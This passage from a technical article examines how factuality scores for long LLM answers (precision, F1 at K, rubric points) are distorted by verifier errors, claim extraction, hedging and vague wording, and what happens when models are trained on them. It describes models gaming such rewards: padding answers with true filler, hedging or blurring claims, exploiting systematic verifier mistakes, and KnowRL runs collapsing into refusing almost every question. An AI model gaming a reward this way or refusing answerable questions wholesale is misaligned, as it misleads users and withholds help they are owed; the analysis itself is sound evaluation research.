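The mistakes roughly double E's lead over B on F1 at 20, because padding also protects an answer's recall when the verifier wrongly rejects claims. E has far more than 20 supported claims, so it can lose several without losing recall, whereas every rejected claim in B lowers both precision and recall.

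Mistakes can change which claims are worth adding too. A claim with probability p of being true passes with probability b + Jp. For precision, the inclusion threshold doesn't move, because the same errors affect the new claim and the old ones alike, and the rule is still p > P. For F1 at K below the target, it falls to

$$p > \frac{S}{T+K} - \frac{b}{J}\cdot\frac{K}{T+K}$$

where S is the number of claims that are actually true. For the earlier answer with five uncertain claims and K = 10, the threshold falls from 0.27 to 0.19, since a false claim now has a one-in-ten chance of counting toward the target.

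Mistaken verdicts have the opposite effect on scores with penalty points. A penalty nine times the reward is meant to make a model state a temperature only if it is more than 90% sure. But if the verifier rejects a tenth of true claims, even a temperature the model is certain of passes only 90% of the time. Stating it then averages zero points, so the model scores at least as well by never giving a temperature.

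The all-or-nothing score suffers most. An answer with S true claims and T − S false ones passes with probability

$$(1-a)^S\, b^{\,T-S}$$

if the mistakes are independent. With a 5% false-rejection rate, a fully true answer of 30 claims passes only 21% of the time. For it to pass 90% of the time, the verifier could reject no more than about 0.35% of true claims. Shorter answers have fewer chances to fail, which is why vague D beats useful C in the table.

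A pass is still evidence that an answer is fully true. Suppose half of a set of 30-claim answers are fully true and half contain one false claim, with a = b = 0.05. About 95% of the answers that pass are fully true, but so are 44% of those that fail. The score could help select good answers from a large pool, but using it as a reward would penalize many good answers.

### When mistakes come in clusters

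The 21% figure assumes the mistakes are independent. If the 30 claims fall into six groups of five, and the claims in each group pass or fail together because they rely on the same web page, the answer passes 74% of the time. If all 30 claims pass or fail together, it passes 95% of the time. The expected precision is 0.95 in each case, but its standard deviation for a single answer is 4 percentage points with independent mistakes, 9 with six groups and 22 with one group.

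Mistakes may also cluster by subject. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects 1% of true claims in nine answers out of ten, and 41% in the tenth, which is about somebody obscure. The average is still 5%. A fully true 30-claim answer then passes 74% of the time on a familiar subject and practically never on the obscure one. The overall pass rate is 67%, far better than the 21% it would be if the mistakes were spread evenly, but it hides a group of questions on which long answers practically never pass, even when every claim is true.

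Godbole and Jia measured how much combining verdicts on claims magnifies real mistakes. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by up to 12.9 percentage points. When they counted a summary as unsupported if any claim in it was, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported summaries by up to 29.8 points. It accepted too many claims, so the stricter score made the summaries look better than they were.

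### Scoring the same answers twice

Some mistakes happen during claim extraction, before verification. Amatya and colleagues found that the extractor often lists different claims on a second run. If it omits the thermometer date in answer B, B's score rises from 19/20 to 19/19, and B passes an all-or-nothing test it would have failed. If it omits the 54 °C in A, a dangerous recipe gets a perfect precision score, and a better verifier can't correct this because it never receives the claim.

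This noise can be as large as the gains researchers are looking for. Amatya and colleagues scored one model twice on 64 prompts, and its F1 at 100 differed by 1.5 points (confidence interval −2.1 to 5.0). Their first estimate of the gain from FactAlign training, 2.7 points, fell inside that interval. They then scored the trained and untrained models together on 190 prompts, with the same judge and search set-up, and again found a gain of 2.7 points, but with a narrower interval (1.3 to 4.2). Scoring both models in one session removed much of the variation they shared.

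Extractors also produce items that aren't claims or that repeat another claim. One list for the singer Mindy Smith included bare song titles, which the verifier marked as supported. Another list included both "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" about the same woman, and each counted as a supported claim.

### Changing the evidence

Amatya and colleagues kept the same verifier but switched the evidence for their biography claims from web search to Wikipedia. Precision fell by about 20 percentage points for the models that gave long answers, and from 0.351 to 0.140 for the untrained model.

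The error formula accounts for the size of the drop. If the web verdicts were correct, switching to Wikipedia would amount to a false-rejection rate of about 0.6 with almost no false acceptances, because Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the web-supported claims and few others. The expected precision is then 0.351 × 0.4, or about 0.14. Some of the claims that lost support may have been in the article, since the search matched keywords in 25-word passages and could have missed them.

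The ranking changed too. FactGRPO and FLAME scored slightly below the untrained model with web evidence but above it with Wikipedia, significantly so for FactGRPO. If the false-rejection rate had been the same for every model, the differences between them would have shrunk, but none would have reversed. The models must therefore have differed in what share of their web-supported claims the Wikipedia passages also supported. The change in ranking matters more than the drop in scores, because a researcher who used only one source would have no sign that the ranking depended on it.

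### A human audit of 300 claims

To see how often the automatic verdicts were wrong, two members of Amatya's team independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, without seeing those verdicts. They judged that 24 of the 300 were not claims. They agreed on 78% of the claims for which both gave a verdict on the web evidence. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims the verifier had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

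These percentages are not 1 − b and 1 − a. They start from the verdict and ask how often it was right, while a and b start from the truth and ask how often the verdict was wrong. Converting one into the other requires the share of claims that the verifier accepts in ordinary use, and the sample was deliberately balanced between accepted and rejected claims. For the untrained model's biographies, that share is about 35%. If the audit's figures held for all of those claims, the evidence would support

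$$0.35 \times 0.97 + 0.65 \times 0.35 \approx 0.57$$

of them. The verifier would then be rejecting about 40% of supported claims and accepting only about 2% of unsupported ones. This is a rough estimate, because the audit was small, mixed biographies with other questions, and left out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which were probably the hardest. Still, the direction is clear enough for Amatya and colleagues to conclude that measured precision is, if anything, too low.

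According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), language models used as judges often give credit to wrong solutions, while rule-based checkers reject correct ones. VeriScore's verifier is also a language model, but it errs mostly by rejecting claims it should accept, perhaps because it has to find support in short search snippets.

### Why missing evidence counts as falsehood

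Even a verifier that reads its evidence perfectly will reject true claims when the evidence is missing. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims, and the score depends heavily on how the scorer treats those that the search results left undecided. Precision is 55% if they count as unsupported, 95% if the scorer drops them, and 97% if they count as supported.

The strict convention counts undecided claims as failures, with good reason. If they earned credit or were left out of the score, a model could invent details about a little-known person without penalty, because no web page would contradict them. Under this convention, though, true claims about that person also fail if no web page supports them.

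Song and colleagues looked at 80 claims to see which kinds failed. The rejected ones had no direct evidence against them. One was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, and no search result mentioned both the era and the stuffed tigers. Others summed up a career or a historical trend, which a reader might infer from many documents but would seldom find stated in one snippet. Such claims are common outside biographies, and non-biographical claims are also longer on average (12 words against 7 in one comparison).

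Using the score as a reward encourages a model to avoid obscure subjects, because a search is more likely to miss support for true claims about them. Suppose the model is 95% sure of a detail about a village church, but a search would find support for only half of such details when they are true. The claim has a 48% chance of passing. If the model is 70% sure of a detail about a famous cathedral, and a search would confirm 95% of such details when they are true, that claim has a 67% chance of passing. The cathedral claim therefore has a higher expected reward, even though it is more likely to be false.

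### Random mistakes and exploitable ones

Random mistakes in verdicts make score comparisons less precise, but more data can compensate. Systematic mistakes depend on something in the answer, such as its wording, so a model in training can learn to produce whatever triggers them.

The best-controlled evidence comes from training on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) reports experiments that trained two models on verdicts from a verifier with specific mistakes built in. Random mistakes slowed learning but left final performance about the same. Consistently rejecting certain correct answers, such as those in a particular format, had the same effect. But when the verifier consistently accepted certain wrong answers, such as any containing a chosen keyword, performance stalled or collapsed.

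A review of such studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), concludes that the harm depends less on how often a verifier errs than on whether the model being trained can find and reproduce the error. It adds that random errors can also lower final performance when the training budget is fixed and a KL penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

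In long answers, a model could learn to put false details into phrases copied from well-known pages, because verifiers often miss unsupported claims with familiar wording. Systematically rejecting correct claims may also do more harm here than in mathematics. If a verifier keeps rejecting correct sums in one format, the model can switch to another and lose nothing, but if it keeps rejecting true claims about obscure people, the easiest way for the model to improve its score is to leave those claims out.

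### True claims that mislead together

Even a verifier that judged every claim correctly would miss some false impressions. Suppose a reply to the chicken question says that medium-rare steak is about 54 °C inside, that chicken is best when juicy, and that a thermometer shows when meat is done. Each statement is reasonable, but a reader could easily conclude that chicken is done at 54 °C. Only checking whether the reply gives a safe temperature for chicken would catch this.

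Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, studied a version of this that happens without intent to deceive. They collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, gave language models passages about those people, and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Those dates belong to two different Dick Hanleys, a swimmer born in 1936 and an American football figure who died in 1970, so both claims pass and the biography's FActScore is 100%.

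Their remedy, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models, all from 2023.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

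Llama scores higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee found that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which makes individual claims likely to be correct, while Tulu was better at distinguishing people who share a name. An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order as the annotators did, but it gave Llama 86.4%, missing about half of the drop from FActScore that the annotators had found.

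Rearranging true events can also mislead. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, split 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events, shuffled the events within each summary, and had GPT-4o mini write them up as a continuous story. In their example, Mike is violent before Amy leaves him and goes out with John. The altered version puts the violence afterwards, so her going out with John seems to have provoked it.

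They then tested whether a score could tell faithful summaries from altered ones. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a faithful summary scores higher than an altered one. Random guessing would give 50%. FActScore reached 50.5%, while GPT-4o mini reached 64.2% when asked to judge each summary as a whole.

Zheng and colleagues also built DoveScore, a claim-level score that takes order into account. It separates events from descriptions and multiplies the share of events that are correct by a measure of how many pairs of correct events are in the right order. It then averages the result with the precision of the descriptions, weighted by how many events and descriptions the text contains. DoveScore reached 65.3%, far above FActScore but only a point above the same model when used to judge the whole text. On the most lightly shuffled stories it reached 57.9%, slightly less than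 the best whole-text judge. Order is also the only relation between facts that it checks, so it would miss a false causal link between correctly ordered facts. Chiang and Lee give the example of a text claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain, an error that neither their score nor earlier ones would catch.

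## Hedged, vague and withheld claims

A model that is unsure of a fact can say how sure it is, say something less specific, leave the fact out, or write about the topic without answering the question. These options differ a lot for a reader, but they may get the same score. In an answer about the temperature of a chicken, they might look like this.

| What the model does | Sentence in the answer | What an extractor may list |
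|---|---|---|
| States its doubt | "I am about 80% sure that the safe internal temperature for chicken is 74 °C." | The bare claim, the claim with the doubt attached, or nothing |
| Is less specific | "Chicken is safe to eat by the time the inside reaches 85 °C." | One true claim |
| Leaves the figure out | "A thermometer shows how hot the chicken is inside." | One true claim about thermometers |
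| Evades the question | "The right temperature for chicken depends on many things." | One claim that is hard to prove wrong |

A cook who follows the sentence about 85 °C gets dry but safe meat, but learns nothing from the sentence saying that it depends on many things. If both sentences pass, each still adds 1 to S and 1 to T.

### What an extractor does with a hedge

A hedge is wording that weakens or blurs a claim, so that a verifier is less likely to call it false. VeriScore has no clear policy on hedges. Song and colleagues instruct their extractor to skip opinion, advice and hypotheticals, including anything with "would be", but they give no rule for "may", "probably" or "I think". In one of their worked examples, the extractor should list a writer's quotation from the basketball player Kevin Garnett but not the writer's comment that NBA history "might have been different" if Garnett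 had played elsewhere.

How the extractor handles a hedge can change the score. Suppose recipe A, with 19 true claims out of 20, now gives the safe temperature as "probably 54 °C". If the extractor strips the hedge, the claim fails and precision stays at 0.95. If it skips the sentence as an opinion, precision is 19/19. If it keeps the word "probably" and a lenient verifier accepts the weaker claim, precision is 20/20. Two of the three outcomes give a perfect score to a recipe that still lists 54 °C as the safe temperature. An extractor that follows VeriScore's instructions literally would also skip "54 °C would be enough", so a model could keep a doubtful claim out of T by changing the verb.

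People also have trouble with such wording. In Song and colleagues' study, three annotators checked the claim that parents can choose traits such as eye colour in their children. Two marked it as supported, but the third called it inconclusive because the search results said only that parents potentially "could".

### Why vague claims score well

If a specific claim implies a vaguer one, the vaguer one is at least as likely to be true. Precision gives both the same credit, so replacing the specific claim with the vaguer one never lowers the expected score.

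In the earlier example, the model was 90% sure of the safe temperature, and deleting that claim raised expected precision from 0.947 to 0.970. Making the temperature vague enough that the claim is 99% likely to be true raises expected precision to 0.977. It also doesn't reduce the number of claims, so it scores higher than deletion on F1 at K too.

VeriScore counts a vague claim as unsupported when it is unclear what the claim refers to. Song and colleagues' annotators could not verify "Martha had passed away" or a statement about an unnamed systematic review, because they could not tell which Martha or which review was meant. "Cooking times vary" passes because its subject is clear and it asserts very little about that subject, a kind of vagueness VeriScore does not penalize.

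An early remedy was to give each answer two scores. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) built TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and had each answer judged separately for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. It is informative only if it helps answer the question. Answer D, the vague chicken reply, would score well on truthfulness and badly on informativeness.

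Amatya and colleagues used the same questions but graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Their results show why a truthfulness score needs to be reported with a second score.

| Model | Correct | Not attempted | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 41.6% | 10.8% | 47.6% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 36.8% | 40.1% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 2.9% | 80.1% |

Judged only on avoiding wrong answers, FactGRPO beats the untrained model, 59.9% to 52.4%. It gets little more than half as many questions right.

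### Giving up detail on purpose

Being less specific can also be a sensible way to avoid errors. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, delete the least certain claims from an answer until the rest is correct with a probability the user chooses. They count an answer as correct if the reference entails it. Abraham Lincoln was born at Sinking Spring Farm in Hodgenville, Kentucky, so "Kentucky" is a correct answer when asked where he was born.

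Their method splits each answer into claims and gives every claim a confidence score. It then needs a cut-off below which to delete claims. To find one, it takes n calibration questions for which somebody has checked the claims. For each answer, it finds the lowest cut-off at which no false claim survives, there or at any stricter cut-off. If α is the error rate the user will accept, the method sorts these n cut-offs and uses the one at position

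$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.1, the chosen cut-off is the 90th when they are ordered from least to most strict. If a new question comes from the same mix as the calibration questions, the cut-off its answer needs is equally likely to fall anywhere in that order, so the 90th has at least a 90% chance of being strict enough.

Mohri and Hashimoto applied this to GPT-4. The share of fully correct answers rose from 30% to 80% on FActScore's biographies and from 75% to 95% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. In both cases, the answers kept most of their claims.

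The guarantee applies to an all-or-nothing score, so it is stricter than a guarantee about precision. It holds on average over questions, so the method can fail more often on obscure subjects and less often on familiar ones. An empty answer counts as correct, and the guarantee doesn't prevent the method from removing a vital claim, such as the safe temperature, if the model is less sure of it than of the rest.

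Deleting a claim can also damage the claims that remain. If a recipe says that chicken is safe at 74 °C and that turkey needs the same temperature, deleting the first claim makes the second useless. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the surviving claims to be coherent as well as factual.

If an answer makes only one claim, deleting it leaves nothing. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) instead rewrites the claim in vaguer terms. It treats vagueness as a soft form of abstention, because a vague claim rules out fewer possibilities than a precise one, and silence rules out none.

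One method is to ask a model the same question many times and have a language model group the answers by meaning. The set starts with the most common answer, others are added in order of closeness, and the language model describes the set in one sentence at each step. If 100 answers about the cooking temperature for chicken include 70 of 74 °C, 20 of 75 °C and 10 of 63 °C, "74 or 75 °C" covers 90 of them. Calibration questions determine how many of the answers a sentence must cover to reach the desired accuracy.

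With this approach, a 7-billion-parameter model was more accurate than GPT-4o on a hard question-answering test. However, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme chose a measure of accuracy that doesn't penalize general answers, so the comparison doesn't show how much detail the smaller model's answers lost.

### A fixed price for errors

A score can also handle doubt by putting a price on errors, as HealthBench's rubric points do. If a true claim earns 1 point, a false one costs L points and silence earns nothing, the inclusion threshold for rubric points becomes

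$$\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With L = 3, the threshold is 75%. Unlike the threshold for precision or F1 at K, it doesn't depend on the rest of the answer. Of the five candidate claims used earlier, a model should state the three with probabilities of 0.9 or more and leave out the other two, regardless of the order it considers them in.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose putting such a rule in the question itself. They argue that most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better by always guessing than by abstaining when unsure. They would instead tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. Setting L = t/(1 − t) gives the threshold above, so a target of 75% means a penalty of 3. Stating the target lets a model adjust its answers to the actual penalty rather than an assumed one.

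The proposal concerns questions that call for one answer, whereas a model can keep collecting points in a long answer. With L = 3, the five chicken answers score as follows.

| Answer | True | False | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E: wrong temperature, padded | 39 | 1 | 36 |
| A: wrong temperature | 19 | 1 | 16 |
| B: wrong thermometer date | 19 | 1 | 16 |
| C: short, right temperature | 5 | 0 | 5 |
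| D: vague, no temperature | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The padded, dangerous recipe (E) wins by 20 points, one for each fact about the history of chickens. Three true filler claims offset any error, and a model can add any number of them. Raising the penalty L above 34 would put E below C, but a model should then state only claims it is more than 97% sure of, and another twenty filler facts would put E ahead of C again.

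Subtracting a small penalty c for every claim doesn't solve this either. The threshold rises to (L + c)/(1 + L), but a certain claim still earns 1 − c, whether it gives the safe temperature or the date when people first kept chickens. The scoring rule has to take relevance into account or cap the number of claims that can earn points.

A points rule can, however, give partial credit for a vaguer claim. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, grade answers against references at several levels of detail, so that both "1961" and "August 4, 1961" are correct for Barack Obama's date of birth, but the full date is more informative. In the chicken example, suppose that "74 °C" earns 1 point, "safe by 85 °C" earns 0.4, and any false claim costs 3. If the model is 98% sure of the vaguer claim, it should give the exact figure when

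$$4p > 0.98 \times 3.4 \iff p > 0.83$$

Below that, the model's expected score is higher with the vaguer claim, and still positive. Unlike precision or a single penalty, the rule therefore rewards a model for being as specific as its knowledge allows.

### Deciding which claims to keep

All these rules depend on the model having a rough estimate of how likely each claim is to be true. *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains models to make this estimate while reasoning, before they write a long answer.

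A model first reasons and answers as usual. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning, and a step counts as reliable if its share of supported claims reaches a cut-off. GPT-5 then rewrites the answer, using only the reliable steps as a source of facts. Its instructions are to state reliable material without hedging and to "downweight, soften, or omit" the rest. The original model then learns from about 5,000 questions to produce both the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answer.

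Averaged over five sets of long-form questions, the scores changed as follows, in percent.

| Model | Precision | Recall at K | F1 at K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 55.1 → 64.1 | 75.0 → 68.7 | 60.6 → 63.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 → 70.8 | 79.4 → 73.1 | 65.6 → 69.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.7 → 72.5 | 79.9 → 78.8 | 67.5 → 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56.4 → 65.3 | 63.2 → 69.2 | 55.8 → 64.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9 → 70.4 | 67.7 → 79.0 | 61.5 → 71.8 |

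Models trained to decline whole questions when unsure did far worse. Their F1 fell to 44.2% for Qwen3 14B and 24.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. This is partly because F1 at K scores a refusal as zero, but the result also suggests that withholding a whole long answer is too coarse a way to handle uncertainty.

The gain seems to depend on both the labels and the filtered answers. Training Qwen3 14B on filtered answers without labels gave an average F1 of 69.7%, and training it on labels with the original answers gave 68.0%, barely above the starting point of 67.5%.

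The Qwen models' answers became 56 to 63% shorter, while their recall fell by only one to six points. The small drop probably reflects how recall at K is calculated more than how much the answers lost, since claims beyond K earn nothing and short answers in the pool of models lower K. The scores also don't distinguish claims the model dropped from claims it made vaguer, although the rewriting instructions allow both.

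Luo and colleagues justify their cut-off with the same decision rule as the additive score. They prove that if a model's probability estimates are off by at most ε, following the rule loses at most (1 + L)ε points per claim. With L = 3 and estimates off by up to ten percentage points, the loss is at most 0.4 points per claim. In their tests, cut-offs of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best, lower than the 0.75 that L = 3 implies. However, they measured success with F1 at K, which itself rewards claims that are more likely false than true.

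VeriScore produced both the training labels and the final scores. If it rejects true claims about obscure subjects, the models may have learned to omit those claims, and their scores would still rise.

### When refusing pays

KnowRL, another of the methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, uses reinforcement learning on short questions. The part of its reward based on the answer is 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. An attempt with probability p of being correct scores 3p − 1 on average, so declining scores higher when p is below 2/3. Subtracting 1 from all three values gives the additive rule with L = 2.

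That threshold is not extreme, but a model that knows few of the answers is below it on nearly every question. It can then maximise its reward by refusing everything, without learning which questions it could have answered. Four of Amatya and colleagues' five runs ended up close to refusing everything. The "cold start" in the table is a preparatory stage in which the model learns from example answers. The learning rate in the released code is ten times the one in the paper.

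| Run | Refusals, first fifth of training | Middle fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, paper's settings | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| No cold start, paper's settings | 7.2% | 33.7% | 96.8% |
| The same, with a bug in the reward repaired | 7.4% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| No cold start, released settings | 65.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Cold start, released settings | 0.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |

The run that avoided collapse probably did so because the model seldom refused during training. The cold start had cut refusals from 22.7% to 3.7% on a test of 300 questions, which left few for the training to reinforce, and the low learning rate kept the model near that starting point. The run's average total reward settled at about −0.64, so it hadn't found a better strategy than refusing.

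The released KnowRL model shows a similar pattern. On 500 items from SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short answers, its reported accuracy rose from 2.00% to 5.71%. This measure excludes refusals, which rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of items. Correct answers fell from 9 out of 449 attempts to 2 out of 35.

That doesn't mean all the refusals were mistakes. The starting model gave about 440 wrong answers and the trained one about 33, so a score with even a small penalty for errors would favor the trained model. But the same score would also favor a program that refuses every question. Two correct answers are too few to show whether the model has learned which questions to decline.

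Other methods showed the same trade-off. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 18.1% to 21.5%, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. FAITH never declined a question, and got 4.9% right and 95.1% wrong. That is 15 more correct answers and about 800 more wrong ones than the untrained model, which declined 81% of the questions.

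These results all come from short-answer questions. A model can only attempt or decline a question with one answer, while a model writing a biography can omit a single claim or make it vaguer. The KnowRL runs show that rewarding abstention can lead to blanket refusal, but they don't show how often this would happen with long answers.

### Honest doubt or evasion

Researchers disagree about whether a hedged answer is a failure. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme are sceptical of stated doubt because readers don't know how much doubt "likely" or "I guess" expresses, and even "an 80% chance" may describe how sure the model is rather than how often it is right. They think such wording makes an answer harder to use or evaluate, and prefer a vague claim stated plainly. But they also object that abstention can withhold valuable information, and the same objection applies to vagueness. A cook who reads "74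 °C, but I'm only 80% sure" has a figure to look up, which a vague answer might not give. Kalai and colleagues' argument against benchmarks that punish uncertainty also supports allowing stated doubt.

One way to distinguish honest doubt from evasion is to check whether hedged claims are false more often than plain ones. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, 12 of them false, and hedge 20. The first model hedges 8 of its false claims, so 40% of its hedged claims are false, compared with 5% of its plain ones, and readers can use the hedges to decide what to double-check. The second hedges only 2 of its false claims, so the rates are 10% and 12.5%, and its hedges are useless for this purpose. If the extractor strips the hedges, both models have S = 88 and T = 100.

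A model that attaches "80% sure" to every claim and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its readers can't tell good claims from bad ones. Luo and colleagues tested whether their trained models' labels could make that distinction. On two of their question sets, the labels separated well-supported reasoning steps from poorly supported ones better than those of untrained models of the same size, with VeriScore's verdicts as the standard. The labels also affected the answers, which grew longer when the researchers switched labels from unreliable to reliable and shorter when they did the opposite. The labels stay in the reasoning, though, so someone who sees only the final answer doesn't learn which claims the model doubted.

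A score could reward stated doubt directly. If a model gives a claim probability q, a standard penalty is (1 − q)² when the claim is true and q² when it is false. The expected penalty is lowest when q is the probability the model actually assigns to the claim, and it rises equally whether the model overstates or understates its doubt by a given amount. The extractor would have to keep each claim's hedge, and someone would have to decide what number "probably" stands for. Adding filler would still improve the score, because a true claim stated with certainty incurs no penalty and lowers the average.

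Vague and omitted claims have no stated probability, so they need a different test. Suppose a model writes a recipe that gives no exact temperature, only a note that temperatures vary. An evaluator can ask the model for the exact temperature 100 times. If it answers 74 °C in 98 of those attempts, the model withheld something it could have stated. If the answers range from 54 °C to 90 °C, the vagueness reflects the model's uncertainty. Someone still has to check a repeated answer, because a model can give the same wrong temperature, such as 54 °C, every time.

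## What happens when models are trained to raise precision

A useful claim raises precision no more than a safe one, so critics often charge that training models to raise precision makes their answers shorter, more hedged, and less relevant, because the models write about whatever is easiest to get right. Any of these changes can happen without the others. For example, a model could write longer answers full of filler, or cover the same topics in vaguer terms.

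Changes in length, relevance and hedging need different measurements. For length, the most useful count is the number of supported claims, because an answer that loses only its false claims gets shorter and better. For relevance, someone has to judge whether each claim helps answer the question. Many studies instead report a win rate, which is how often a judge, usually another language model, prefers the trained model's answer to the untrained model's. A win rate below 50% shows that something got worse, but not what. For hedging, someone has to count the hedged, vague and withheld claims before and after training.

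### Early preference training

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) trained two small models, Llama 1 and Llama 2, with a method called FactTune. Each model wrote several answers to every question, and FActScore measured the precision of each answer. When two answers to the same question had different scores, they formed a training pair for DPO, with the more precise answer marked as preferred. Only precision decided the preference, so a short answer could win. The table compares the models before and after training, on people and medical conditions that were not in the training data.

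| Model and task | True claims per answer | False claims per answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, biographies | 13.8 → 14.8 | 12.2 → 3.8 | 56.8% → 81.2% |
| Llama 2, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 70.1% → 89.5% |
| Llama 1, medical questions | 10.8 → 10.9 | 6.3 → 4.5 | 63.0% → 70.7% |
| Llama 2, medical questions | 11.8 → 12.5 | 6.8 → 3.5 | 63.5% → 78.3% |

Llama 1's biographies got shorter, from about 26 claims to 19, but the net drop was entirely in false claims. The number of true claims rose in all four rows. Paid human checkers rated the accuracy of Llama 1's biographies at 58% before training and 85% after, so the gain wasn't just an artefact of FActScore.

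Training with a variant of FactTune did reduce the number of true claims. The variant turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score, instead of checking the claim against Wikipedia. With this reward, the average number of true claims in Llama 1's biographies fell from 13.8 to 10.6, although precision still rose to 78.3%.

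Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured how such training affects a model's general ability to follow instructions. They fine-tuned the much larger Llama 2 70B on answers written by people, then used DPO to train it for instruction following, for precision, or for both. The claim counts below are for biographies. The win rates compare each version with the one trained only for instruction following, on 805 general instructions.

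| Training after fine-tuning | True claims | False claims | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Instruction following | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both | 23.7 | 30.3 | 44.9% | 51.7% |

Training for precision alone removed about three false claims and one true claim per biography. On two other sets of factual questions, it removed about ten false claims per answer, while the number of true claims rose or fell by only about one.

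The judge preferred the precision-trained model's answers more often than those of the model it started from, but less often than those of a model trained for instruction following. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that training for precision alone can weaken instruction following is therefore right only in comparison with training for instruction following. One reason for the improvement over the starting model may be that Lin and colleagues discarded training pairs in which one answer followed the instruction much better than the other, so a precise but unhelpful answer seldom became the preferred one.

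They also found that the results depend on which model writes the preferred answers. In a pilot study with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, DPO on the model's own most precise biographies raised the number of true claims per biography from 13.4 to 15.4. When the preferred biographies came instead from a version of the model that could look facts up, the number of false claims per biography rose from 23.7 to 34.9. The looked-up biographies were more accurate, but they seem to have trained the model to state details it hadn't learned.

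### Whether answers get shorter

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, measured how much precision depends on length without training the model. They asked GPT-4o for answers of 100 to 500 words, varying only the requested length. In biographies of 183 people, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

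If the number of claims is proportional to the number of words, about 89.5% of the claims in a biography's extra 400 words are true. Cutting those words would then remove eight or nine true claims for every false one.

Zhao and colleagues also looked for the cause. They put errors into the opening sentence of biographies and had GPT-4o continue. The remaining sentences had a precision of 91.2%, compared with 90.8% when the opening was unchanged, so early mistakes don't seem to lead to many later ones. The amount of text already written didn't matter either. They conclude that a model runs out of its most reliable facts and then states less certain ones. GPT-4o would gain only about four points of precision by writing a fifth as much. A weaker model might gain more, because it would run out of reliable facts sooner.

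Chen and colleagues made the most detailed comparison of training methods. They trained Llama 3.1 8B in several ways and tested each version on six sets of questions. First, they had the original model write ten answers to each of about 3,000 questions, reasoning at length before each answer, and fine-tuned it on the most precise answer to each question. All later training started from this fine-tuned model.

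For preference training, they paired answers to the same question that differed by more than ten points in precision but by no more than about 10% in length. They matched lengths because more accurate answers tend to be shorter, so DPO can otherwise teach the model to write much shorter answers.

For online reinforcement learning, the model wrote four answers to each question, and training favoured those whose reward was above the average of the four. The full reward, FactGRPO, is

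$$r = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J$$

where J is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term rewards precision, the second the detail level, and the third relevance and general quality. Setting λ or μ to zero removes a term, so the separate effects become visible. Here GPT-4o judged the win rates against the untrained model.

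| Training | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Fine-tuning on the most precise answers | 55.9% | 17.5 | not reported | 51.0% |
| Length-matched preference training | 67.8% | 25.7 | not reported | 37.8% |
| Online, precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Online, precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
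| Online, precision and relevance (μ = 0.1) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
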